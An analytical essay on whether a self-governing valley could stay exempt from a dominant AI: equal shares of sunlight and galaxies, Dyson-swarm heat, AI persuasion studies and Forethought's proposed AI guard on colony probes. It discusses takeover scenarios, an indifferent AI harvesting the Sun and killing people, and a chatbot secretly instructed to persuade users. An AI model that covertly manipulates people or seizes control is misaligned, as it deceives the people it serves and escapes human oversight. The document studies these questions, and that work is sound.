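The choice between these versions matters more in space than on Earth. Jacobin's *Keep Capitalists Off the Moon* (2022) criticizes Rebecca Lowe's report for the Adam Smith Institute, which makes a Lockean case for owning land beyond Earth. The article objects that a tiny handful of very rich people would plan and carry out space exploration and extend Earth's inequalities to the solar system. Equal shares would answer much of that objection, at least when people first received them.

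### Dividing the Sun

*Splitting the Sun Equally*, a 2026 blog post, sketches how equal shares might work. Everyone owns one nine-billionth of the Sun's power output. Anyone can collect that much for free, but a company whose solar panels collect more has to rent the extra sunlight. Owners set prices for their slices in a shared database, and the state matches the company with the cheapest unclaimed slice and gives the company thirty days to pay. The rent would work like the payments Alaskans receive from oil money. Cheating would be difficult because solar panels are hard to hide.

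The figures in this table are the author's own calculation, for a population of 8.3 billion.

| | Watts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | About 2.2 billion times the sunlight reaching Earth |
| One person's equal share | 4.6 × 10¹⁶ | Over 2,000 times present world energy use |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | The shares of about four people |
| The valley's 10,000 shares | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | About 2,700 times the sunlight reaching Earth |

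The third row matters most to farmers. As the post acknowledges, equal division doesn't protect the sunlight that now falls on Earth, so a cloud of solar collectors could shade the valley's fields without breaking any rule. The post suggests heavy fees for blocking an inhabited planet's light. But simply setting aside the whole Earth's sunlight would take only four people's shares.

Everyone else would also lose very little if the valley kept its shares. World energy use now averages about 2,400 watts per person. An equal share of the Sun's output is about 19 trillion times that, or roughly 44 doublings. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds about the same amount to a person's welfare. If energy works the same way, and the AI would otherwise have divided the valley's shares among everyone else, the valley's departure would leave each of them worse off by less than two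 millionths of one doubling. If a tenth of humanity left with its shares, each remaining person would be worse off by about 0.15 of a doubling.

This calculation would not persuade someone who wants the universe to contain as many happy minds as possible. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if computers could run minds as efficiently, the valley's shares could support about 2 × 10¹⁹ of them. To that person, leaving the valley's sunlight unused would be an enormous loss, even though it is one part in 830,000 of the total. The claim that exemption requires little sacrifice therefore depends on people caring less about each extra unit of energy as they get more, as most people probably do with what they want for themselves.

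### AI 2040 and the galaxies

The most ambitious recent plan of this kind is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, writes that people would then give AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government, including control of nuclear weapons, while elected and unelected human leaders kept making ordinary policy. The plan's many AIs would together hold much of the power of a dominant AI.

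The scenario covers ownership of space in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Alexander says the team kept this material out of the main text because it worried that policymakers in Washington would be put off by a discussion of which type of auction should allocate galaxies.

Under the scheme, everyone receives an equal share of the reachable universe and may sell it. A commenter on Guthmann's *In Defense of ASI Socialism* (2026) estimated "extremely roughly" that each person would get an Earth-sized piece of the cloud of collectors around the Sun, a star in the Milky Way and a galaxy. The Earth-sized piece seems somewhat generous, since by the table's figures one share equals only about a quarter of the light that Earth intercepts. If the Milky Way has 400 billion stars, each person could have 48 of them rather than one.

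*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a critical reply, describes several refinements that appear in the epilogue or the supplement:

- People might have to wait for some time before they could sell.
- Resources might be released in stages, with 10% distributed at once, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium.
- A tenth of resources might go to people who had behaved altruistically.

The supplement argues that the method of division matters because, if people expect bargaining power to settle the shares, they will spend the years before superintelligence competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. The proposal also needs a way to enforce people's claims. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) quotes the supplement's suggestion of a machine guard on every colonizing spacecraft.

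Guthmann would rather have no private shares. He proposes that the state take control of all capital just before superintelligence arrives, then hand it to an AI with instructions to give everyone a good and roughly equal life. He thinks this would provide plenty even if it were only 1% as efficient as the capitalist alternative. The plan might provide for people as well as private shares would, but they would own nothing they could withhold, trade or take elsewhere.

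### Whether people may sell

The valley's people want almost nothing that is in space. A star would typically take thousands of years to reach, and they would happily trade all their galaxies for the hills where their river rises. A buyer who cared about the distant future might be just as happy to agree. If people may sell their shares, the valley's people could therefore use theirs to buy protection against a dam.

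A galaxy might not sell for much, however, because everyone else would have one to sell too. The world's assets are now worth very roughly $500 trillion, and about 20 billion galaxies may be within reach. If buyers spent everything they had, each galaxy would sell for $25,000, and the valley's 24,000 galaxies would bring in about $600 million. Real buyers would spend far less, although they might be far richer by then.

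*Contra AI 2040* objects to letting people sell their galaxies freely, because those who were rich when AI took over human work could buy up everyone else's and keep them forever. The scenario's epilogue treats this result as tolerable, on the grounds that even the permanent underclass would be rich by 2026 standards. *Contra AI 2040* compares the scheme to the privatization of Russian industry after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled most of the companies.

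The reply's remedy is to make the shares inalienable. Their owners could not sell them, pledge them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. American law already restricts people in similar ways, since they can't sell their organs or sign over their Social Security benefits. An inalienable share does block some trades that would help both sides, but the reply points out that people can't sell themselves into slavery either, however willing they are. (Nozick thought that a free system would let them.)

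The comparison with slavery depends on what the share is for. According to the reply, usable energy determines how long a person can live, so someone with 1,000 galaxies would live roughly 1,000 times as long as someone with one. A farmer in the valley who wants to die at eighty, as her mother did, loses no years by selling her share. But her granddaughter may want a much longer life, and will not have the energy for it if the farmer has sold the family's galaxies.

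A share that its owner can rent out but not sell would suit both the farmer and her granddaughter better. The farmer could put the rent toward the hills upstream, and her granddaughter would still inherit the slice. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares choosing how to spread wealth to choosing between cash and food stamps for poor people. A share that can be rented out but not sold falls somewhere in between. However, *Splitting the Sun Equally* warns that if owners can choose their tenants, solar companies could require their employees to rent them sunlight cheaply.

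### Which baseline fixes the share

If the baseline is life before the AI, the valley's people are owed very little. They used only the sunlight that fell on the valley, which for an area of 1,000 square kilometres might average 2 × 10¹¹ watts, or less than a billionth of their equal shares. The AI could therefore keep everything else as long as it left them their daylight, fields and river.

If the baseline is a world where nobody built the AI, the size of the share depends on when people would have reached the asteroids and who would have owned them. Nozick's proviso has a similar difficulty, because it requires a comparison with a world where things stayed unowned. He acknowledged that how to set this baseline needed more investigation than he gave it.

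An equal share gives the valley a definite and enormous amount, but it is harder to justify to people who are already wealthy. *Contra AI 2040* would accept a first round of distribution that reflected existing wealth if that were politically necessary, as long as most resources stayed unallocated. Farmers with little money would get a small share in that round.

Charity might make up the difference. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander tells readers who worry about being left behind that, even if a few oligarchs take everything, their worst case is owning a terraformed moon, because Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. He is partly joking, but a tenth of one such fortune could support the valley for as long as the valley lasted. This support would still be a gift, so no rule would be broken if it never arrived.

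### Newcomers and copies

An equal division must also specify when it happens. If resources are divided only once, among everyone then alive, people born later will have only what somebody chooses to give them. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander imagines a population a thousand years later made up of eight billion immortal people who remember the old world and 92 billion born since. He expects the older group, after a thousand years of investing, to be "as gods" compared with the newcomers.

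Now suppose the state redivides the Sun's output whenever the population changes. With 100 billion people, each share would be about 3.8 × 10¹⁵ watts, or some 190 times present world energy use. But if the population grew by 1% a year, a share would shrink to today's average energy use per person in about 3,100 years. The valley could keep its population steady and still lose nearly all of its share because other people had large families.

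Minds that can copy themselves would greatly speed this up. *Splitting the Sun Equally* describes a person made of simulated neurons who buys a lot of computing power, runs a million copies of herself, uses their shares of sunlight to manipulate the market and then archives all but one. While running, the copies would hold about a hundred times as much sunlight as the whole valley. If she started alone and doubled her number every day, her copies would outnumber the rest of humanity in 33 days.

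In the discussion below *Contra AI 2040*, its author suggests counting all the copies of one person as a single owner. This would stop people from gaining shares simply by copying themselves. But copies that lived apart for fifty years would have different friends, memories and opinions, and it would be hard to justify giving each of them only a millionth of a share. Someone could also raise millions of children who weren't copies and train them to vote and trade as she wished. The author thinks that forcing children to share one's values would raise serious human rights concerns, but as with the valley's school, somebody would have to decide when an upbringing had gone too far.

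Another rule would make parents provide for each child out of their own shares. People would then gain nothing by copying themselves, and other people's large families would not reduce the valley's share. But a girl with nine siblings would start with much less than an only child. Releasing resources in stages would help her, because people born too late for one round could take part in the next. *Contra AI 2040* proposes allocating everything within 1,000 light-years now and assigning each later shell of the same thickness through a future competition or civic process. Mistakes in one round could be corrected in the next, but nobody in the valley today could be sure what later rounds would bring.

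### Using a share without the AI's machines

The people in the valley couldn't use much of this energy on Earth. If one person's share ended up as heat here, it would add about 90 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, which is more than a third of the sunlight Earth now absorbs and more than twenty times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Nearly all of the energy would have to stay in space, where they have no machines and don't want any.

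The valley's people could still live on the rent. Suppose the AI dams their river and they lose ten cubic metres of water a second. Present desalination plants could replace that water with about 130 megawatts, not counting pumping, which is less than a trillionth of the valley's shares. But the water would come through a pipe from a plant that the AI built and ran, so the valley's people would depend on the AI every time they watered a field. Locke required that what is left for others be "as good" as well as "enough", and water supplied this way may not be as good as the river.

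A commenter on *Splitting the Sun Equally* observes that no individual on Earth could use such a slice directly, and proposes that owners assign their slices to projects they like, such as making Mars habitable. The commenter expects AIs to run most of these projects. A resident who wanted no part in the AI's order would therefore have to leave her slice idle. Her refusal may matter a great deal to her, but she would still need other resources to live on.

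A reserved share in space therefore suits people who object to the AI governing them but don't mind selling it sunlight. Someone who objects to both needs land, water and tools on Earth, where they are much scarcer than sunlight. The AI's wealth might make other people more willing to part with some of these, but only if they cared more about what they got in return.

### Whether property would survive

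All of these schemes assume that a dominant AI would respect people's property. Lermen (2026), in *On Owning Galaxies*, thinks this very unlikely. He argues that property rights are entries in government databases and last only while somebody with enough power enforces them. The Aztecs were rich in gold, but the Spanish had stronger forces and took it. Even an AI that nominally respected property could find a legally binding way to get people to sign everything over, because people would be hopelessly outmatched in trading with it. If there were many AIs, they might respect one another's property but not that of humans. And an AI that truly cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over.

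Alexander replied in the comments that nobody gets anything if the AI is hostile, but that a well-behaved AI would not necessarily be a moral reformer. It might follow a specification much like today's, serving its users and obeying national law. In that case, political and business leaders would ask such AIs how to get through the transition safely, and the new order would grow out of the old one, with money still worth something. The people in charge would be rich and have good reason to protect their wealth, and a revolution would be as hard to organize as revolutions usually are.

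Lermen answered that companies wrote these specifications for chatbots and that training a model to follow one may not give the model that goal. He also pointed out that OpenAI's specification instructs its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, which gives little reason to expect them to defend anyone's title to a star. Another commenter expected the officials who controlled the AI to replace the old owners, as barbarian lords replaced Roman patricians. Alexander thought these officials would need so much help from existing elites that they would probably keep money in use. Even if he is right, the valley's farmers would be relying on rules that powerful people kept for their own benefit.

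LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) finds reason for optimism in the history of industrial capitalism. Marx saw real dangers in it and predicted a crisis, but wages rose, inequality fell and political power spread. LawAI credits liberal institutions, including property rights and freedom of contract, with steering early industrial countries away from the worst outcomes. But owners in those countries also needed workers' labour. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explains that hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, so labour became worth more as capital accumulated. An AI that does all the work removes this protection. Trammell concludes that inequality will probably grow without strong redistribution. *Dos Capital*, a reply to his essay, lists the assumptions behind this forecast, including that humans can still make rational investments when machines are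 smarter than they are, and that private property claims are "indefinitely respected at unlimited scale".

Lermen's comparison with the Aztecs assumes that the AI, like the Spanish, wants what other people have. If its designers had written the valley's shares into its goal, it could respect them without giving up anything it wanted. His last argument counts much more against old fortunes than against equal shares. A benevolent AI might see no reason to honour someone's stock in an AI company, but it could have a very good reason to ensure that 10,000 people had enough to live on as they chose. Making the shares inalienable would partly address his worry about contracts, because people couldn't sell them or give them away, although a clever enough AI could still persuade people to rent them out for almost nothing.

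The phrase "at unlimited scale" suggests that modest claims might last longer than vast ones. If a few thousand people who had never left their valley owned 24,000 galaxies, later generations might well find that absurd and take the galaxies back. Those generations would have much less reason to take the valley's fields and river, which are also what its people most want to keep.

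## Physical and informational effects that cross an enclave's border

The rest of the world will go on affecting the valley's fields and river even if nobody ever takes them. The river carries whatever people upstream put into it, the wind brings smoke and pollen, and traders bring colds and news. UniGov would police pollution and block unwanted media. A dominant AI could do far more, but some effects would be much easier to keep out than others, and a few would be almost impossible to keep out.

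### Who pays to keep an effect out

The dam is an easy case because an AI with solar collectors in space could easily get the same power somewhere else. The river's ten cubic metres a second, falling 100 metres through turbines, would produce at most about 10 megawatts, enough for perhaps 8,000 American homes.

Pollen is a harder case because keeping it out of the valley means restricting the neighbours. Suppose outsiders grow engineered maize, the valley's farmers don't want it crossing with theirs, and the AI forbids anyone to plant it within five kilometres of the border. If the valley is roughly circular, that strip covers about 640 square kilometres, nearly two-thirds of the valley's own area. People who accepted the AI's rule would live under an extra restriction for the sake of people who refused it. The AI might instead offer the outside growers maize that sheds no pollen, but they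 may not want it.

The AI could control influenza by testing every trader at the border, or by wiping out the disease everywhere else and leaving the valley's people alone. The second method needs no orders or checkpoints. But after fifty years without influenza, the valley's people would have little immunity and would depend on the AI never letting the disease return.

### Enclosing the Sun

An AI that wanted much more energy might surround the Sun with solar collectors. Such a structure is usually known as a Dyson sphere, or a Dyson swarm if it consists of separate satellites, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who popularized the idea in 1960. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, lists harvesting the Sun among the things a superintelligent AI could do that would transform conditions on Earth. Whether the valley would notice depends on the design. The estimates that follow are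 the author's own, and they assume that:

- Earth stays in its present orbit.
- The collectors absorb all the sunlight that reaches them.
- All the energy they capture turns into heat, which they radiate into space.
- They radiate this heat evenly, unless the AI designs them to do otherwise.

The third assumption is the most important. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that a Dyson sphere must radiate all the energy it consumes as waste heat, unless it sends some out in another form, such as radio waves.

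Earth needs very little of the Sun's light. From the Sun, Earth looks like a disc of radius r = 6,371 kilometres at a distance d = 149.6 million kilometres. Its share of the Sun's output is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius d:

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² = (6,371 / 299,200,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

But the AI would have to leave a much bigger hole than this figure suggests, because the Sun is far wider than Earth. If the collectors orbited at Mercury's distance, a hole that gave Earth a view of the whole Sun would have a radius of about 430,000 kilometres. Most of the light passing through it would miss Earth, so the AI would give up about 0.0014% of the Sun's output, or about 30,000 times what Earth receives.

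The hole would also have to follow Earth around the Sun. If it stopped moving, Earth would be dark in less than a day. The AI could avoid this by leaving a permanent ring-shaped gap in the plane of Earth's orbit, but it would lose about 0.7% of the Sun's output, over 500 times as much as it would lose through the hole. The valley's people would have good reason to prefer the ring because nobody would need to steer it.

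### Waste heat

Either kind of gap would preserve Earth's daylight, but the collectors' heat is a bigger problem. The Sun emits about 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts (Haynes, Lide and Bruno, 2016, *Geophysics, Astronomy, and Acoustics*). At Earth's distance this power spreads over 2.8 × 10²³ square metres, or 1,361 watts per square metre facing the Sun. Collectors inside Earth's orbit would absorb the power as light and release the same amount as heat, so about 1,361 watts per square metre of infrared would reach Earth. With no gap, Earth would be completely dark but would receive about as much energy as it does now.

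With a gap, sunlight adds to the infrared and roughly doubles the incoming energy. A planet's absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it absorbs, so doubling that power multiplies the temperature by about 1.19. This would raise Earth's average surface temperature from 15 °C to nearly 70 °C, before counting changes in clouds and water vapour. An AI could therefore kill everyone in the valley even if it kept a promise to leave them their sunlight.

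The AI could put the collectors beyond Earth's orbit instead. Peters (2025) concludes in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* that only a sphere of that kind could both keep its solar cells cool enough to work and let life on Earth survive. But the effect on Earth depends heavily on the sphere's distance. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports his finding that a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 °C.

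Suppose a complete shell lies at R times Earth's distance from the Sun. Its area grows with R², so each square metre must shed 1361/R² watts outward to get rid of the Sun's power. If its inner face is as warm as its outer face, it sends the same amount inward. Earth is inside, and the infrared comes from every direction, so every square metre of Earth's surface receives

1361 / R² watts

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a warming effect of about 4 watts per square metre.

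| Shell's distance from the Sun (Earth's = 1) | Extra heat per square metre of Earth's surface | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 340 watts | As much as Earth now receives from the Sun, averaged over its surface |
| 10, just beyond Saturn | 13.6 watts | More than three times the effect of doubling carbon dioxide |
| 30, at Neptune | 1.5 watts | Over a third of that effect |
| 37 | 1.0 watt | A quarter of that effect |

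To keep the extra heat below 1 watt, the AI would need a shell well outside Neptune's orbit, and it might not have enough material to build one. Peters also describes a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. According to pv magazine, it would cover 22% of the sky around the Sun and need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon. A complete shell of the same thickness at 37 times Earth's distance would need about 30 times the mass of the Earth, or about 15 times the combined mass of the rocky planets, though thinner collectors would reduce this.

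The partial sphere would supply 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 °C. For the valley's farmers, a warming of 3 °C would be like moving every field about 450 metres downhill.

The AI could also direct the heat away from Earth. Collectors inside Earth's orbit could aim it above and below the plane of the planets' orbits. A complete shell beyond Earth is harder, because the AI would have to keep the inner face colder than the outer one by constantly moving heat outward. Making the inner face shiny wouldn't help, because the trapped infrared would bounce around inside until it reached the same level as before.

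A guarantee about the valley's climate would also restrict how much power the AI could bring down from space for eight billion other people. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) points out that extra starlight sent down to a planet warms it further. If the world used about 25 times as much power as it does now, all from space, the waste heat alone would reach 1 watt per square metre.

A complete shell beyond Earth would also hide the stars. The AI could fix lights to the inside where the stars would have appeared, but the valley's people would then be looking at the AI's picture of the sky.

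With enough care, the AI could probably capture most of the Sun's output without harming the valley. But it would have to keep replacing broken collectors and clearing debris from the gap for as long as the structure lasted. The valley would therefore be exempt from the effects of an enclosed Sun only while the AI it had refused kept doing this work.

### Whether an AI would take the trouble

An AI that cared nothing for people would have no reason to provide this service. In 2024, Yudkowsky argued against the hope that it would spare Earth anyway because Earth needs so little of the Sun's light. He compared the AI to a billionaire with a fortune of $170 billion, of which Earth's share of the sunlight corresponds to about $77. Billionaires don't send $77 to everybody who could use it just because they can afford to. An AI whose goal always benefits from more energy would gain a little by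 taking Earth's share of the light and nothing by leaving it. *But why would the AI kill us?* makes the related point that an indifferent AI can harvest both the Sun and living things on Earth.

The argument is convincing for an AI that is completely indifferent to people, but one with even slight concern for them might accept such a small loss. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50% than 99%, and asks how much more an AI would gain by killing people. *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, a forum question, considers a moderately "nice" AI that leaves Earth alone but turns the rest of the solar system into collectors, and suggests that such an AI could probably redirect sunlight to Earth with few resources.

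But an AI that cared only slightly about the valley's farmers might not give them what they want. Billionaires give money away, but they usually decide what it's spent on. Similarly, the AI might move the farmers to a comfortable space station with artificial hills and take the Earth apart for materials.

Unlike Yudkowsky's billionaire, a well-disposed AI has a reason to share. If its goal includes what people would want on reflection, leaving light for Earth serves that goal. A reader commenting on *on eating the sun* argues that even a vaguely democratic system with some respect for human rights probably wouldn't dismantle the Sun, because most people would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies. If so, the valley would get its sunlight because billions of outsiders want theirs. The valley's river has no such protection, because nobody else needs it. Outsiders might also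 accept a planet 2 °C warmer if the AI cooled their houses and grew their food indoors, leaving only the valley's farmers to object.

### Natural variation as a threshold

No AI could reduce its effects on the valley to zero. Weather is chaotic, so even the heat from one extra factory on another continent would eventually change the day a storm arrived. If that counted as a breach, exemption from effects would be impossible for a trivial reason. A more sensible rule might exclude changes smaller than natural variation.

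Sunlight is one example. NASA's *Solar Irradiance Science* reports that the Sun's output varies by about 0.1% over its eleven-year cycle, and NASA's *Solar Irradiance Datasets* reports variations of 0.1% to 0.3% over the Sun's 27-day rotation. Earth receives an average of 340 watts per square metre over its whole surface, so 0.1% is 0.34 watts per square metre. A complete shell would meet this standard at about 63 times Earth's distance from the Sun.

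Although the two changes are the same size, the Sun's output rises and falls again, while the shell's heat would be permanent and its warming would accumulate. If doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the Earth by about 3 °C, a constant 0.34 watts per square metre would warm it by about a quarter of a degree.

The weakness is clearer with a river. Suppose its yearly flow has a standard deviation of 20%, so that it is within 20% of the average in about two years out of three. An AI could take 10% of the water every year without making any single year look unusual. But over 25 years, chance would move the average flow by only about 20% / √25 = 4%, so a permanent loss of 10% would stand out against a good historical record. The rule should therefore compare long-run averages and the frequency of droughts and floods rather than single years. It should also add up everything the AI does to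 the river, because otherwise ten projects could each take 1% and pass the test separately.

With those corrections, the rule seems reasonable for side effects. For practical purposes, the AI would leave the valley unaffected if nature could easily have produced the same weather and river over several decades. But it can't excuse deliberate harm. If influenza killed four people in the valley one year and twelve another, an AI following the rule could murder someone every winter and stay well within natural variation.

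The rule is also of little use for information. One more letter is a negligible change in the volume of the valley's mail, but it could persuade the council to sell the river.

### How persuasive an AI can be

AI systems can already change people's minds better than experts can, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about something non-political, the AI moved people by about 14 points and the humans by much less:

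| Persuader | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |

The debaters had voted on which proposals to argue for and had spent about eight paid hours on research. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised them by about 7 pence.

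The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation with the AI would therefore probably not turn the valley's residents against their way of life, but an AI that talked to them every week could keep renewing the effect.

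Those participants had agreed to a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of an AI that argues covertly during ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

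The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion was equivalent to a shift of 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance, and the open conversation to a shift of 21 points. If the valley has 7,000 adults, those shifts are 70 votes and 1,470 votes.

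Hidden persuasion worked poorly partly because there were few chances to use it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in that group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. The mentions were also short, and people who received more of them were no more persuaded. Users in this group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

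A dominant AI would face fewer of these obstacles. It could create openings by influencing events as well as what people read about them, and dissatisfied users would have no rival to switch to. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could catch hidden persuasion by checking a chatbot's answers, but the auditors would need a dominant AI's permission. However, Velez and colleagues chose basic income as their topic because few Americans have firm opinions about it. The valley's people have built their lives around refusing the AI and would probably be much harder to persuade.

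### Whether a valley that trades stays independent

The valley could avoid the larger effect by refusing to talk to the AI, but it would have a harder time avoiding people who do. A wool buyer who consults the AI every morning will repeat some of its opinions over lunch, and rules about media won't prevent that.

Neither experiment tested second-hand persuasion, but the results with debaters give some reason to hope it would be weaker. The debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, yet this raised their average effect by only about 1 point, which could have been chance. A wool buyer can't recite 37 factual claims in a quarter of an hour, as the AI did, so the AI would lose much of its advantage by working through him. But he might visit for thirty years, and the valley's people would trust him more than they would a stranger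 in an experiment. An AI could also choose which buyers to send.

The valley might ask the AI to promise never to try to influence it, directly or through visitors. A well-disposed AI could keep that promise and still have a large influence. Suppose the buyer asks it for something to read on the journey, and it can predict that one novel will start an argument in the valley about schooling while another won't. Even refusing to recommend anything would affect what he brings, so the AI has no neutral choice. It could try to pick what he would have read in a world without it, but nobody can observe that world.

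The valley could instead stop trading, but it would lose most of its medicines. Or it could let in goods and keep conversation with outsiders to a minimum, as some strict religious communities do. This would reduce the AI's influence on opinions, but residents would still learn about the outside world from its goods. If imported tablets cure a disease the valley's clinic can't treat, residents have a strong reason to think well of the world outside.

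The buyer may influence the valley's people without arguing with them. If he mentions that his 130-year-old grandmother has taken up skiing, they will learn something true and important about life under the AI. Their daughters may leave because of it, even if the AI never wanted them to. The AI could prevent this only by forbidding him to talk about her, which would mean censoring what the valley's people hear.

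## Whether an enclave can be left unwatched

Effects can also cross the border in the other direction. The valley mostly exports wool and cheese, but a virus could leave the same way and kill people who had no quarrel with the valley. A dominant AI that protects everyone else therefore has a reason to care what the valley's people build, even if it doesn't care how they live.

### The security argument

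1. A dominant AI stays dominant only while nobody can threaten it, and it can keep other people safe only while nobody can kill them in large numbers.
2. An enclave with enough knowledge, equipment and time could build a rival AI or a weapon of mass destruction.
3. So the AI must either know that no enclave is building such a thing or make sure that none can.
4. To know, it has to inspect the enclave. To make sure, it has to limit what the enclave may have.
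5. Inspection and limits are both rules that the AI enforces on the enclave.
6. So no enclave can be exempt from all of the AI's rules.

Step 2 is hard to believe of the valley if the threat is a rival AI. The valley's 10,000 people can't make advanced computer chips, and an AI that commands the resources of the solar system would be far ahead of any AI they could run. A weapon is a more serious worry because it wouldn't have to match the AI to kill a great many people before the AI could respond.

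Step 3 leaves out the possibility that the AI could let the valley build whatever it liked and stop anything dangerous at the border. Whether that would work depends on the weapon.

### How easy mass destruction could become

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. He expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities, and that governments would have responded with informers, police raids and the confiscation of glass.

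Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody has drawn one yet. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, the world can't reliably solve its gravest coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

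Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

A dominant AI would end the semi-anarchic condition except in places it didn't watch. The valley has glass, metal and batteries. Its people plan no attack, but the founders can't vouch for all their descendants, and Bostrom's argument depends on a few people he calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people. At exactly one in a million, there would be a 1% chance that the valley contains such a person today. If people there live to about 80, some 125,000 people will live in the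 valley over the next thousand years, and the chance that at least one belongs to the residual is about 12%.

Better schools or kinder parents wouldn't remove much of the danger. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would use an easy weapon for mass destruction might reduce the risk from it by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would need, and one might be enough. He concludes that if a single malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens would be a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it refused out of respect for privacy. By the same reasoning, the valley would be delinquent if it refused monitoring. But his argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, so it doesn't justify the AI monitoring how people in the valley worship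 or what they teach about history.

### A guard on every probe

Forethought makes a similar case about colonies around other stars, and proposes a guard modelled on the "nightwatchman state", Nozick's term for a government that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. If one colony conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. Some harms would also leave nobody to punish the culprit. Forethought worries most about suffering on an astronomical scale, a wasteful race for resources, and experiments or weapons that could destroy everything within reach. It considers a failure somewhere among billions of galaxies "a statistical inevitability".

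The guard would work as follows:

1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent AI as a guard.
2. The guard keeps a decisive advantage over everyone in the colony. It may have to monitor the growth of industry and the creation of any other superintelligent AI.
3. It lets no further probe leave unless the probe carries a copy of the guard.
4. It audits how people use computing power and other resources, and stops whatever a universal code forbids.
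5. It updates its rules when a legitimate authority tells it to, for instance after everyone has voted for a new prohibition.

People could also ask the guard to enforce contracts between distant stars, and it might collect taxes for public goods. Otherwise, the colonists would govern themselves however they wished. The guard would not be allowed to enforce anything beyond the code, and Forethought says it would probably oppose the scheme without a guarantee of this.

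Forethought raises several objections to its own proposal. A bad code might last forever. Extensive monitoring might make life worse for people who value privacy or self-determination. And a bug shared by every guard would endanger every colony at once, because the guards could overpower all of them. Varying the guards' design reduces that risk but makes it more likely that some guards are flawed. If each design has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, using one design means a 1% chance that all the guards fail together. With ten independent designs, that becomes almost impossible, but the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to nearly 10%, and a single unguarded colony might be enough to destroy the rest.

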